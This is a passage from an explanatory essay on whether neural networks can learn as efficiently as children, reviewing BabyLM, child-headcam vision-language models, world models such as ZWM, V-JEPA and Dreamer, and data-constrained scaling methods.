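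These models have learned much less about the world. On EWoK, a test of basic physical and social knowledge, they scored within a few points of chance. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats EWoK as a secondary measure because its results seem noisy, but even a noisy test should separate models with this knowledge from models that are guessing. Another study in the 2025 proceedings found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at detecting when a speaker breaks the conventions of conversation. The 2026 competition added a test of physical common sense, the English part of Global PIQA, which the organisers kept secret until shortly before the deadline, according to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026).

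The models also can't reliably learn a new task from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research in which the parts of a network that support this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Ten passes through 100 million words total only a billion words. This inability is probably the models' most important difference from children, who can learn the rules of a board game from a short explanation.

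### Matching words to sights

Some everyday knowledge may be hard to learn from words alone. But pictures didn't help in the BabyLM contest, where no entry that used them beat the baselines in 2024 or 2025. Those pictures came with captions, whereas children hear words while looking at all sorts of things.

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a contrastive network on 61 hours of video from one SAYCam child. It learned to match what people said with the frames from the same moment. Given a word such as "ball" and four frames, it picked the right frame about 62% of the time, where guessing would score 25%. This was the first good evidence that a network could learn the names of objects from one child's recordings. However, those test frames came from the same child's video, and the score fell to about 35% on unfamiliar pictures of objects on plain backgrounds.

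In May 2026, Lin, Rust and colleagues reported a broader test in *EgoBabyVLM*. They trained two kinds of model on similar amounts of material from four sources: CLIP+, which is contrastive like Vong's network, and LLaVA, which learns to write captions. The test has about 3,700 questions on nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of sentence, using words from each model's training data. Guessing would score 50%.

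The researchers also measured how closely the words in each source match the pictures. They used a separate, well-trained network to compare each sentence with its own frame and with a random one. A score near 0 means the sentence matches its own frame hardly any better than a random one.

| Training data | Match between words and pictures (0 to 1) | CLIP+ (% correct) | LLaVA (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
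| Photographs with captions | 0.92 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| Instructional videos | 0.19 | 56.1 | 51.5 |
| Video from adults' wearable cameras | 0.02 | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| BabyView | 0.01 | 53.6 | 50.5 |

After training on BabyView, both models performed close to chance. A parent may say "Where did you put your cup?" while the camera points at a carpet, and the models treat the image of the carpet as a match for the sentence.

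Poorly matched speech may be only part of the problem. When Lin and colleagues gave three-quarters of the photographs the wrong captions, CLIP+ still scored 61.2%, well above its result on BabyView. Either far fewer than a quarter of the sentences in BabyView describe anything in view, or something else about the recordings also makes them hard to use. The sentences are half as long as the captions, and the frames are blurrier and probably look less like the test pictures.

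LLaVA fell to 50.9% with the same wrong captions, so mismatches harm some designs much less than others. Lin and colleagues think better methods could extract more from BabyView, and they have turned the test into a public challenge that allows no other training data.

### Predicting the next frame from a few patches

Networks have done better at learning about objects and movement from the same video. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, a Stanford study from April, describe a network called the Zero-shot World Model, or ZWM. "Zero-shot" means that it does a task without any training or examples for that task. It learns as follows:

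1. The training program takes two frames, between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart, and divides each into 1,024 small patches.
2. The network gets the whole first frame but only 10% of the second, or about 102 patches chosen at random.
3. It predicts the pixels of the whole second frame, and training reduces the squared error.

The training task separates appearance from motion. Suppose a hand is sliding a red cup across a table. The network has to get the cup's appearance from the first frame, because the few patches from the second frame don't show the whole cup. It then has to use those patches to work out how far the cup has moved, which the first frame can't show. A single patch with part of the rim on it may be enough to place the whole cup.

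To test how much the patches contribute, Aw and colleagues measured the error only on parts of the second frame that always stayed hidden. Revealing ten patches removed about 65% of the error, and revealing 102 removed about 90%. They also trained a version that was given only 10% of each frame, so that it couldn't take appearance from one and motion from the other. This version did worse on every task they compared.

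### Finding an object by nudging it

The trained network can find the outline of a cup in a photograph, although nobody has shown it an outline:

1. The program uses the photograph as the first frame. In an otherwise hidden second frame, it places one patch of the cup, perhaps part of the handle, 30 pixels to the right of its original position. It leaves the corners of the picture unchanged, which tells the network that the camera hasn't moved.
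2. The network fills in the rest. In its training videos, cups moved together with their handles while tables stayed put, so it draws the whole cup 30 pixels further right.
3. The program measures how far each point has moved. Points on the cup have moved about 30 pixels and points on the table hardly at all, so the points that moved form the outline.
4. It repeats this in eight directions and combines the results.

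To measure how far a point has moved, the program adds a small white dot at that point in the first frame and runs the network with and without the dot. If the dot is at column 100 and the two predictions differ most at column 130, the point has moved 30 pixels to the right. The same method gives depth when the two frames come from a left and a right camera, because nearer points shift further between them.

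The table shows results for the version with a billion weights. BabyZWM is the network trained on all 868 hours of BabyView. The supervised systems learned from labels for the task in question.

| Task | BabyZWM | V-JEPA 2 trained on BabyView | Supervised systems | ZWM trained on about 7,000 hours of varied video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a point between two frames (% correct) | 65.0 | 21.5 | 58.0–62.5 | 74.0 |
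| Judge which point is further away (% correct) | 89.3 | 68.0 | 88.3–100 | 96.1 |
| Outline an object (% overlap) | 50.0 | 37.3 | 50.6 and 62.2 | 61.0 |
| Predict what a moving hand does to objects (% correct) | 95 | 37 | – | 100 |

BabyZWM is competitive with systems trained with labels, but some of the comparisons favour it. One supervised system for tracking points normally uses a whole video, and it scored 74.5% when given one. On depth, BabyZWM got two pictures of each scene, while the supervised systems that scored below 90% got only one. The supervised system that also got two pictures made no mistakes.

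A second network, trained on only 132 hours of video from one child, recorded when the child was between 9 and 30 months old, did about as well on most tasks. It still did so when trained on the video just once, in order of the child's age, with clips shuffled only within each day or a shorter period. This is much closer to a child's experience than V-JEPA's training on 128 hours of video, which repeated each clip about 2,000 times.

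V-JEPA 2 may have learned more from BabyView than the table suggests. It doesn't predict pixels, so the researchers couldn't nudge a patch and look at the result. For the first three tasks, they compared its representations of different patches instead. When they tested the smaller BabyZWM the same way, its score for outlines fell from 49.6% to 41.7%, not far above V-JEPA 2's 37.3%. It still followed points much better than V-JEPA 2, with 52.6% correct. ZWM's advantage therefore comes partly from what it learned and partly from how the researchers get answers out of it.

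### How much physics does it know?

The physics test contains 100 pairs of frames in which a hand moves one or two objects. For example, the hand may push one object into another, or remove whatever an object is resting on. The network gets the first frame, the hand's new position and a few pieces of unchanged background, and must predict the rest of the second frame.

A prediction counts as correct if it is nearer to the true second frame than to the first. If a hand slides a cup ten centimetres, a prediction of six would normally pass. The measure also covers the whole picture, so drawing the hand in its new position helps even if the cup is in the wrong place. Aw and colleagues therefore also measured the main object's movement by itself, counting a prediction as right if its error was at most half of the true movement. By this measure BabyZWM was right 91% of the time overall, and 83–84%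 when one object was resting on another.

The test covers only a fraction of a second and leaves out object permanence, which Aw and colleagues regard as mainly a test of memory. A network that gets two frames has no information about a ball that rolled behind a sofa five seconds earlier. ZWM also makes a single prediction, so, like other networks trained on squared pixel error, it blurs the picture when several outcomes are possible. It has learned how things move when something touches them, which is a useful part of intuitive physics, but researchers haven't tested it on most of what V-JEPA's surprise scores were supposed to measure.

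Aw and colleagues argue that the results challenge the core-knowledge view that babies are born with extensive knowledge of objects, because ZWM learned from ordinary video which things move together. But the researchers wrote the procedure that nudges a patch and treats everything that moves with it as one object, which is close to Spelke's principle that objects hold together. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution could have supplied such procedures, which are short enough to fit in the genome. If so, babies would start with a way of dividing a scene into objects, as PLATO's need for outlines also suggested.

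### A tie between two guessers

*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, a New York University study from December 2025, reached the more pessimistic conclusion that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough to give models like V-JEPA intuitive physics. The study's V-JEPA model trained on SAYCam scored 50% on IntPhys 2, while V-JEPA 2, which had trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%.

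Guessing would also score 50% on IntPhys 2, so the tie doesn't show that nearly 3,700 times as much video makes no difference. The test may be too hard for these models to show what they learned from the extra video. Chance could also easily produce a difference of two points, or hide one.

On Aw and colleagues' easier physics test, a V-JEPA 2 model scored 96% after its usual training but 37% after training on BabyView. The choice of training video evidently affects V-JEPA 2's performance a great deal, at least in predicting what happens when a hand pushes something. The tie on IntPhys 2 is therefore better evidence that V-JEPA models lack some ability the test requires, perhaps memory, than that a child's video trains them as well as a million hours of video from the internet.

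### What the recordings leave out

When a child pushes a cup off a table, a camera can record how the push looked and sounded, but not the child's intention, the effort or the feel of the cup. A network trained on the video therefore lacks information about which events the child caused on purpose, which makes it harder to separate causes from coincidences.

An experiment with kittens suggests that moving around can matter a lot for learning. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark except for sessions in a small carousel. One kitten walked around while another rode in a basket that copied its movements, so both saw much the same things. Afterwards, only the kittens that had walked put out their paws as they approached a surface and avoided an apparent drop. The others learned to do so quickly once they could move about freely. This is strong evidence that seeing isn't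 enough for learning to guide movement, but it doesn't show that an animal has to act to learn that hidden objects persist.

The New York University researchers suggest using BabyView's measurements of camera movement, which could supply a little of what is missing. The measurements would help a network distinguish the child's own movement from the movement of objects, but they would not record what the child's hands were doing or what the child felt.

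Head cameras capture some of a child's choices about what to look at, because children tend to turn their heads towards whatever interests them. A network trained on the video benefits from those choices but can't make its own. If it can't predict whether a block will support a cup, it can't learn the answer until the video shows a child trying it, whereas a child can try it straight away and repeat the experiment with a smaller block.

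Children also have people to teach them. Lin and colleagues note that a speaker's gaze and pointing help a child work out what a word refers to, and that speech is often about something that has just happened or is about to happen. A model that pairs each sentence with the frame from the same moment makes little use of these cues or of the events before and after, even when the frame shows the pointing hand.

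In the winning entry to BabyLM's contest with a teacher model, the student model continued a story and a Llama model marked the result for coherence, readability and creativity. The student averaged 54.4, compared with 63.0 for the best baseline that learned from text alone. This is weak evidence against the value of teaching, because the two models also differed in other ways and a mark for a story is not much like the help a toddler gets. A parent can wait until the child is looking at a cup before saying "cup", and can correct the child who calls it a bowl.

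## Can more computation make up for missing data?

BabyLM limits training to ten passes over the data to keep the comparison with children fair, but an engineer who has too little data has no reason to stop there. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) notes that computing power keeps growing exponentially while good text stays scarce. It examines how far extra computation can lower a model's loss when the amount of text is fixed, and proposes a scaling law for this situation. Developers can use the extra computation on the recorded data, or have a system learn a model of its surroundings and practise inside that model.

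### Reading the same text again

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 language models to find out how much repeating the training data helps. At the time, most large models were trained on each text only once. One model with 8.7 billion weights, trained on 44 billion tokens four times, had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

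Later passes are worth less. The researchers fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text, D′, that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15.

| Passes over the text | Worth this many times the distinct text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
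| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

Repetition can therefore stand in for at most 16 times as much text, and that figure is optimistic because the formula ignores overfitting. Some models trained for 44 passes got worse partway through. Repetition also takes a lot of computation. With 100 million tokens, the best results took about 7,000 times as much as a single pass with a network of the size Chinchilla's rule recommends.

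### Getting more passes out of a small library

More recent work has focused on overfitting. Baron, Berman and colleagues (October 2026) found in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that an earlier training recipe for 100 million tokens stopped improving at about 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations and then got worse. They made two changes to the recipe.

The first was weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, making it harder for a network to memorise its examples. The earlier recipe used the same amount for every run. Baron and colleagues found that the best amount grows with the size of the network and the number of passes. With four times as many passes, the best amount is about 2.5 times as large.

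They also trained several networks from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. Networks that have overfitted tend to make different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them. With 10¹⁹ operations, these changes lowered the loss from 3.35 to 3.27, and with ten times as many operations it fell below 3.20. The overall drop from 3.35 to 3.20 reduces perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty, from about 28.5 to 24.5, or by 14%. More computation kept helping, but ten times as much brought only a fairly small improvement.

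An ensemble is slow to use because every member has to process the text. *Pre-training under infinite compute*, whose best training method needed about a fifth of the usual data, addressed this by training a single network, an eighth of the ensemble's size, to imitate the ensemble. The smaller network kept 83% of the benefit.

Other methods do more computation on each token. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* runs the text through the same layers repeatedly, which adds computation without adding weights that could overfit. With 100 million words, its model beat a version of GPT-BERT, the strongest BabyLM baseline, on every test. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (November 2026) feeds a network's internal activity back into its later computation. This made better use of computation than extra passes did, but only reliably when the training data had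 more than about 75 distinct tokens per weight. Commercial models easily meet that condition. A network trained on only a child's 100 million words would have to be tiny, with fewer than about 1.3 million weights.

These savings are useful, but small compared with the gap between models and people. If repetition gave its full factor of 16 and a better training recipe gave another factor of five, a model could match one trained on 80 times as much text. Leading models are trained on at least 100,000 times as much text as an eighteen-year-old has read. Making the network larger adds less than another factor of ten under the Chinchilla formula, and the three gains probably overlap, so their combined effect would be smaller than their product.

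### Writing new text from old

Instead of repeating its text, a model can write variations on it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, start from the observation that documents are often related, as a novel is to the screenplay of its film. Ordinary training treats each document separately and mostly misses this. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a language model on the available text in the usual way.
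2. Use a separate network to turn every document into a representation, and pair up documents whose representations are similar.
3. Train the language model further, so that it predicts the second document of a pair from the first.
4. Give this model real documents and have it write a new, related document for each.
5. Train a fresh model on the real and synthetic documents together.

Given a forum post that reviewed coffee houses in San Diego, for example, the model wrote an essay about espresso machines and beans.

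Yang and colleagues compared three models, each of which had 3 billion weights and processed the same number of tokens. One was trained on the real text repeated 20 times, one on a mixture of real and synthetic text, and one on far more real text. The table gives their average scores on six sets of questions.

| Training text | 200 billion tokens processed (% correct) | 1 trillion tokens processed (% correct) |
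|---|---|---|
| Real text, repeated (10 or 50 billion distinct tokens) | 47.7 | 55.4 |
| The same real text plus synthetic text | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| Far more real text (200 or 482 billion distinct tokens) | 53.2 | 57.1 |

The synthetic text recovered 42% of the gain from extra real text in the smaller experiment and 48% in the larger one. A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes later disputed, also includes a model with 6 billion weights and gives a figure of up to about 60%.

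The comparison leaves out the computation needed to pair the documents and write the new ones. In the smaller experiment, a network twice as large, trained only on repeated real text, scored 50.4%. This was slightly more than the smaller network trained with synthetic text, so it isn't clear that writing synthetic text was the better use of computation. About 15% of the synthetic documents had factual errors in the smaller experiment and 9% in the larger one, compared with 2% of real documents.

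Simple rephrasing helps too. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each web document up to 32 times, which had the same effect as having 1.48 times as much real text. Joining the rewrites into one long document, or inserting explanations into the original, raised that figure to 1.80.

### Practice on patterns without meaning

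Some of what a language model has to learn may not depend on language at all. To continue almost any sequence, it helps to work out the rule behind it and to remember what came much earlier. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, tried to teach these skills with moving patterns on a grid, before the model had read any text:

1. A program creates a small network with random weights that never change. This network is the rule. It sets the next state of each cell from the cell itself and its eight neighbours.
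2. The program fills a grid of 12 by 12 cells at random, with ten possible states per cell, and applies the rule over and over.
3. It compresses the recording with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, and discards recordings that shrink to less than half their size, because they are too predictable.
4. It cuts each grid into blocks of two by two cells. A block has 10⁴ possible versions, and each version becomes a token.
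5. The language model learns to predict the next token. Every recording has its own rule, so the model has to work the rule out from the earlier grids.
6. The model then trains on text as usual, keeping all its weights except those that turn tokens into representations and back.

A first stage of training on only 164 million tokens of patterns lowered the final perplexity of models with 1.6 billion and 3 billion weights by 4–6% on text, mathematics and code. These models also reached the ordinary model's final perplexity 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. Surprisingly, the patterns worked better than a first stage of 1.6 billion tokens of real text.

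*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, October 2026) found a more mundane explanation for at least part of this. The team repeated one of the experiments and got a similar gain of 5.4%. They then made the random starting values of the token representations smaller. This change alone improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, and practising on patterns no longer gave any advantage. With total computation held equal, training again on the same 100 million tokens of real text lowered the loss more than practising on patterns did.

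One result does support the original idea. When training on the patterns used extra computation instead of taking it from the text training, it still helped models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, even with good starting weights. With a billion tokens, the advantage disappeared. Training on artificial patterns may therefore provide a small amount of useful prior knowledge to a learner with as little language as a child. The models also quickly lost their skill with the patterns once they began training on text. Mixing the patterns in throughout training prevented this but didn't clearly improve the models' predictions of text.

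### Learning a model and practising inside it

Text is a fixed record, whereas a system that acts can collect new data. Each new piece may be costly, though, because a robot can move only so fast and may break something. Model-based reinforcement learning gets more out of each real action. In the Dreamer systems, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed, it works as a loop:

1. **Observe.** The system acts for a while and stores what it saw, what it did and what reward it got.
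2. **Model.** It trains a network on these records to predict the next representation and the next reward from the current representation and an action.
3. **Imagine.** Starting from a stored moment, it chooses actions and lets the model predict their results, without touching the real environment.
4. **Improve.** It adjusts its choices towards those that led to more predicted reward, and then goes back to acting.

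The last step matters because the model is never exactly right. If each predicted step has a 1% chance of being wrong, a chain of 100 steps is entirely correct only 37% of the time. Dreamer therefore predicts only short sequences and uses another network to estimate later rewards. When the system acts again, the results also reveal errors in its model.

Shengjie Wang and colleagues' EfficientZero V2 (2024) uses its model before each move as well. It picks candidate actions, simulates what might follow each, and spends most of the simulations on the promising ones. It also re-evaluates old records with its current model, so it can learn from one real game several times.

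A standard test gives a system 100,000 actions in each of 26 Atari games, or about two hours of play per game. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, EfficientZero V2 had a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. Its results varied widely between games, and it beat the tester in only 15 of them. In Asterix it scored about 62,000 points to the tester's 8,500, but in Private Eye it scored 100 to the tester's 70,000.

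The essay Byrnes disputed points out that the failures are mostly in games with few rewards or large spaces to explore. In Private Eye, the player has to search a town for clues before earning much. A system that has hardly ever been rewarded has no goal to practise for, so more imagining doesn't help it. People start with an idea of what a detective is looking for, just as they expected keys to open doors in Dubey and colleagues' game.

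### Minecraft from recordings

Dreamer 4 (2025) learns without collecting new observations. Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap trained its world model on about 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play, including the players' mouse movements and key presses. The rewards came from notes in the dataset on events such as collecting wood. The system first learned to imitate the players, then practised entirely inside its model. In the real game, it became the first system trained only on recordings to get diamonds, a task that takes a long series of steps. OpenAI's earlier system VPT did worse despite using about 100 times as much data. But Dreamer 4 reached diamonds in only 0.7% of its hour-long attempts.

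When the researchers supplied action labels (the mouse and keyboard data) for only 100 of the 2,500 hours of recordings, the model predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as it did with all the labels. It had apparently learned how the game behaves from the pictures and needed the labels only to connect key presses to changes on the screen. This is close to what LeCun hoped for in 2020, though in a game whose rules never change.

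A system that practises inside a model can still need a lot of real data. Waymo's simulator is also a learned model, according to the same essay, and Waymo uses it alongside millions of miles of real driving.

### Robots that plan in representations

V-JEPA 2 scored only 57.5% on IntPhys 2, but in June 2025 Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta used it to control a robot arm. They kept the video encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings from a public dataset. The recordings included the arm's positions and movements but didn't need rewards or task descriptions.

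A person gives the robot a picture of the goal, such as a cup in a new place. The program samples hundreds of movements and predicts the representation that each would lead to. It keeps the movements whose predicted representations are closest to that of the goal, samples new ones similar to them, and repeats this several times. The arm carries out the best movement, and the planning starts again. Each movement took about 16 seconds to plan.

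The team tested the model in two laboratories that had contributed none of the training data. The arm moved a cup to its goal in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%, though for these tasks the researchers also supplied pictures of the intermediate stages. They had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked. Before training on the 62 hours of robot data, the model was also pretrained on more than a million hours of internet video, which is over 170 years of a person's waking life. The method therefore reduces the need for scarce robot data by using a very large amount of video, which is easier to get.

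Recordings of people can also reduce the amount of robot data needed. In *DexRoam* (September 2026), Zhou, Yuan and colleagues had people do household tasks, such as pouring water, while wearing a virtual-reality headset with a camera. They then converted the movements into ones that a two-handed wheeled robot could make. When they added these demonstrations to the robot's own, average success over five tasks rose from 29% to 56% with one robot model and from 32% to 57% with another.

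The researchers then varied the number of robot demonstrations for three of the tasks. With 50 human demonstrations per task, the first model did as well with 25 robot demonstrations as it had with 50 robot demonstrations alone. The second model came within five percentage points, or one attempt in 20. The total number of demonstrations rose from 50 to 75, but fewer of them were robot demonstrations, which are hard to collect. With no robot demonstrations, the robot never succeeded. Ten improved its performance sharply, which suggests that the human recordings taught the models what to do but not how the robot's body would respond.

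### What a single picture leaves out

More training also can't supply information that a model's training target leaves out. *Frozen in a Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this for speed in some JEPA world models. These models learn to predict the representation of the next frame, but each representation comes from a single frame, so the target leaves out speed.

A sharp picture of a pendulum at the bottom of its swing looks the same whether the pendulum is moving left or right, so both cases have the same representation. A model that has only this representation will do best, on average, by predicting something between the two outcomes. A larger encoder or longer training can't fix this, because the picture doesn't show which way the pendulum is moving. Similarly, a planner given only a still picture of the goal can't determine whether to stop there or pass through at full speed.

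Zhang and colleagues tested four published versions of LeWM, a small world model of this kind. Linear probes recovered objects' positions with an R² of about 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For velocities, R² was around 0, even when the probe used the representations of three frames. In one test, two scenes looked identical but their objects had opposite velocities. After six seconds, the real objects were more than 230 pixels apart, but the model's two predictions differed by less than 1% of that distance.

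To fix this, the researchers give the model a second list of numbers, calculated from the differences between successive frames, and have it predict both lists. When the system had to stop at a goal, this reduced its final distance from the goal by 55% for a pendulum and 64% for a pole balanced on a cart, compared with a model that had only the current frame. Networks that carry a memory from frame to frame, as Dreamer's do, can also track speed. In two of three simulated settings, such a network predicted motion about as well as the new method or better.

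Ordinary V-JEPA models process clips of 16 frames, so the argument doesn't apply to them directly. The robot version of V-JEPA 2 encodes one frame at a time, but it also gets the arm's recorded positions and plans slow movements, for which speed matters little. Speed would matter more for a task like catching a falling cup.

### Does imagined practice count as data?

EfficientZero V2 needs two hours of play if only real games count, and much more if simulated games count too. The LessWrong essay uses such systems to argue that deep learning can be sample-efficient when developers make it a priority. Byrnes replied that this argument leaves out the simulated play, which is most of the practice. He gave the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, which by his count trained on 40 million games against itself. If it were shown to need only 100 real games to learn the rules and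 could simulate the rest, he would find that interesting but "still care about the 40,000,000 number".

He adds that mental practice takes time. Someone playing chess in their head isn't paying much attention to anything else, so the practice replaces sensory data rather than adding to it. By the same reasoning, training a language model on the same text four times gives it four times the practice, even if it reduces the amount of text needed.

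According to the essay, real experience is the scarce resource. A robot can break a cup only once, but with a learned model it can imagine breaking it a thousand times, so such a model is the natural way to learn a lot from a few real events. Byrnes accepts this for engineers who have plenty of computation and little data, but objects to using it as evidence that networks learn as efficiently as brains.

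Byrnes seems right about that, unless brains also do a great deal of hidden practice. One reader of the essay suggested that people might run unconscious simulations far faster than real life, which Byrnes finds implausible. Rats' brains do some hidden practice: when the animals rest or sleep after running through a maze, their brains replay the route up to about 20 times as fast as they ran it. If a person did this at top speed throughout eight hours of sleep, they would get 160 hours of practice a night, ten times as much as in their waking day. That could make up for a tenfold difference in experience but not a thousandfold one, and V-JEPA made about 2,000 passes through its 128 hours of video.
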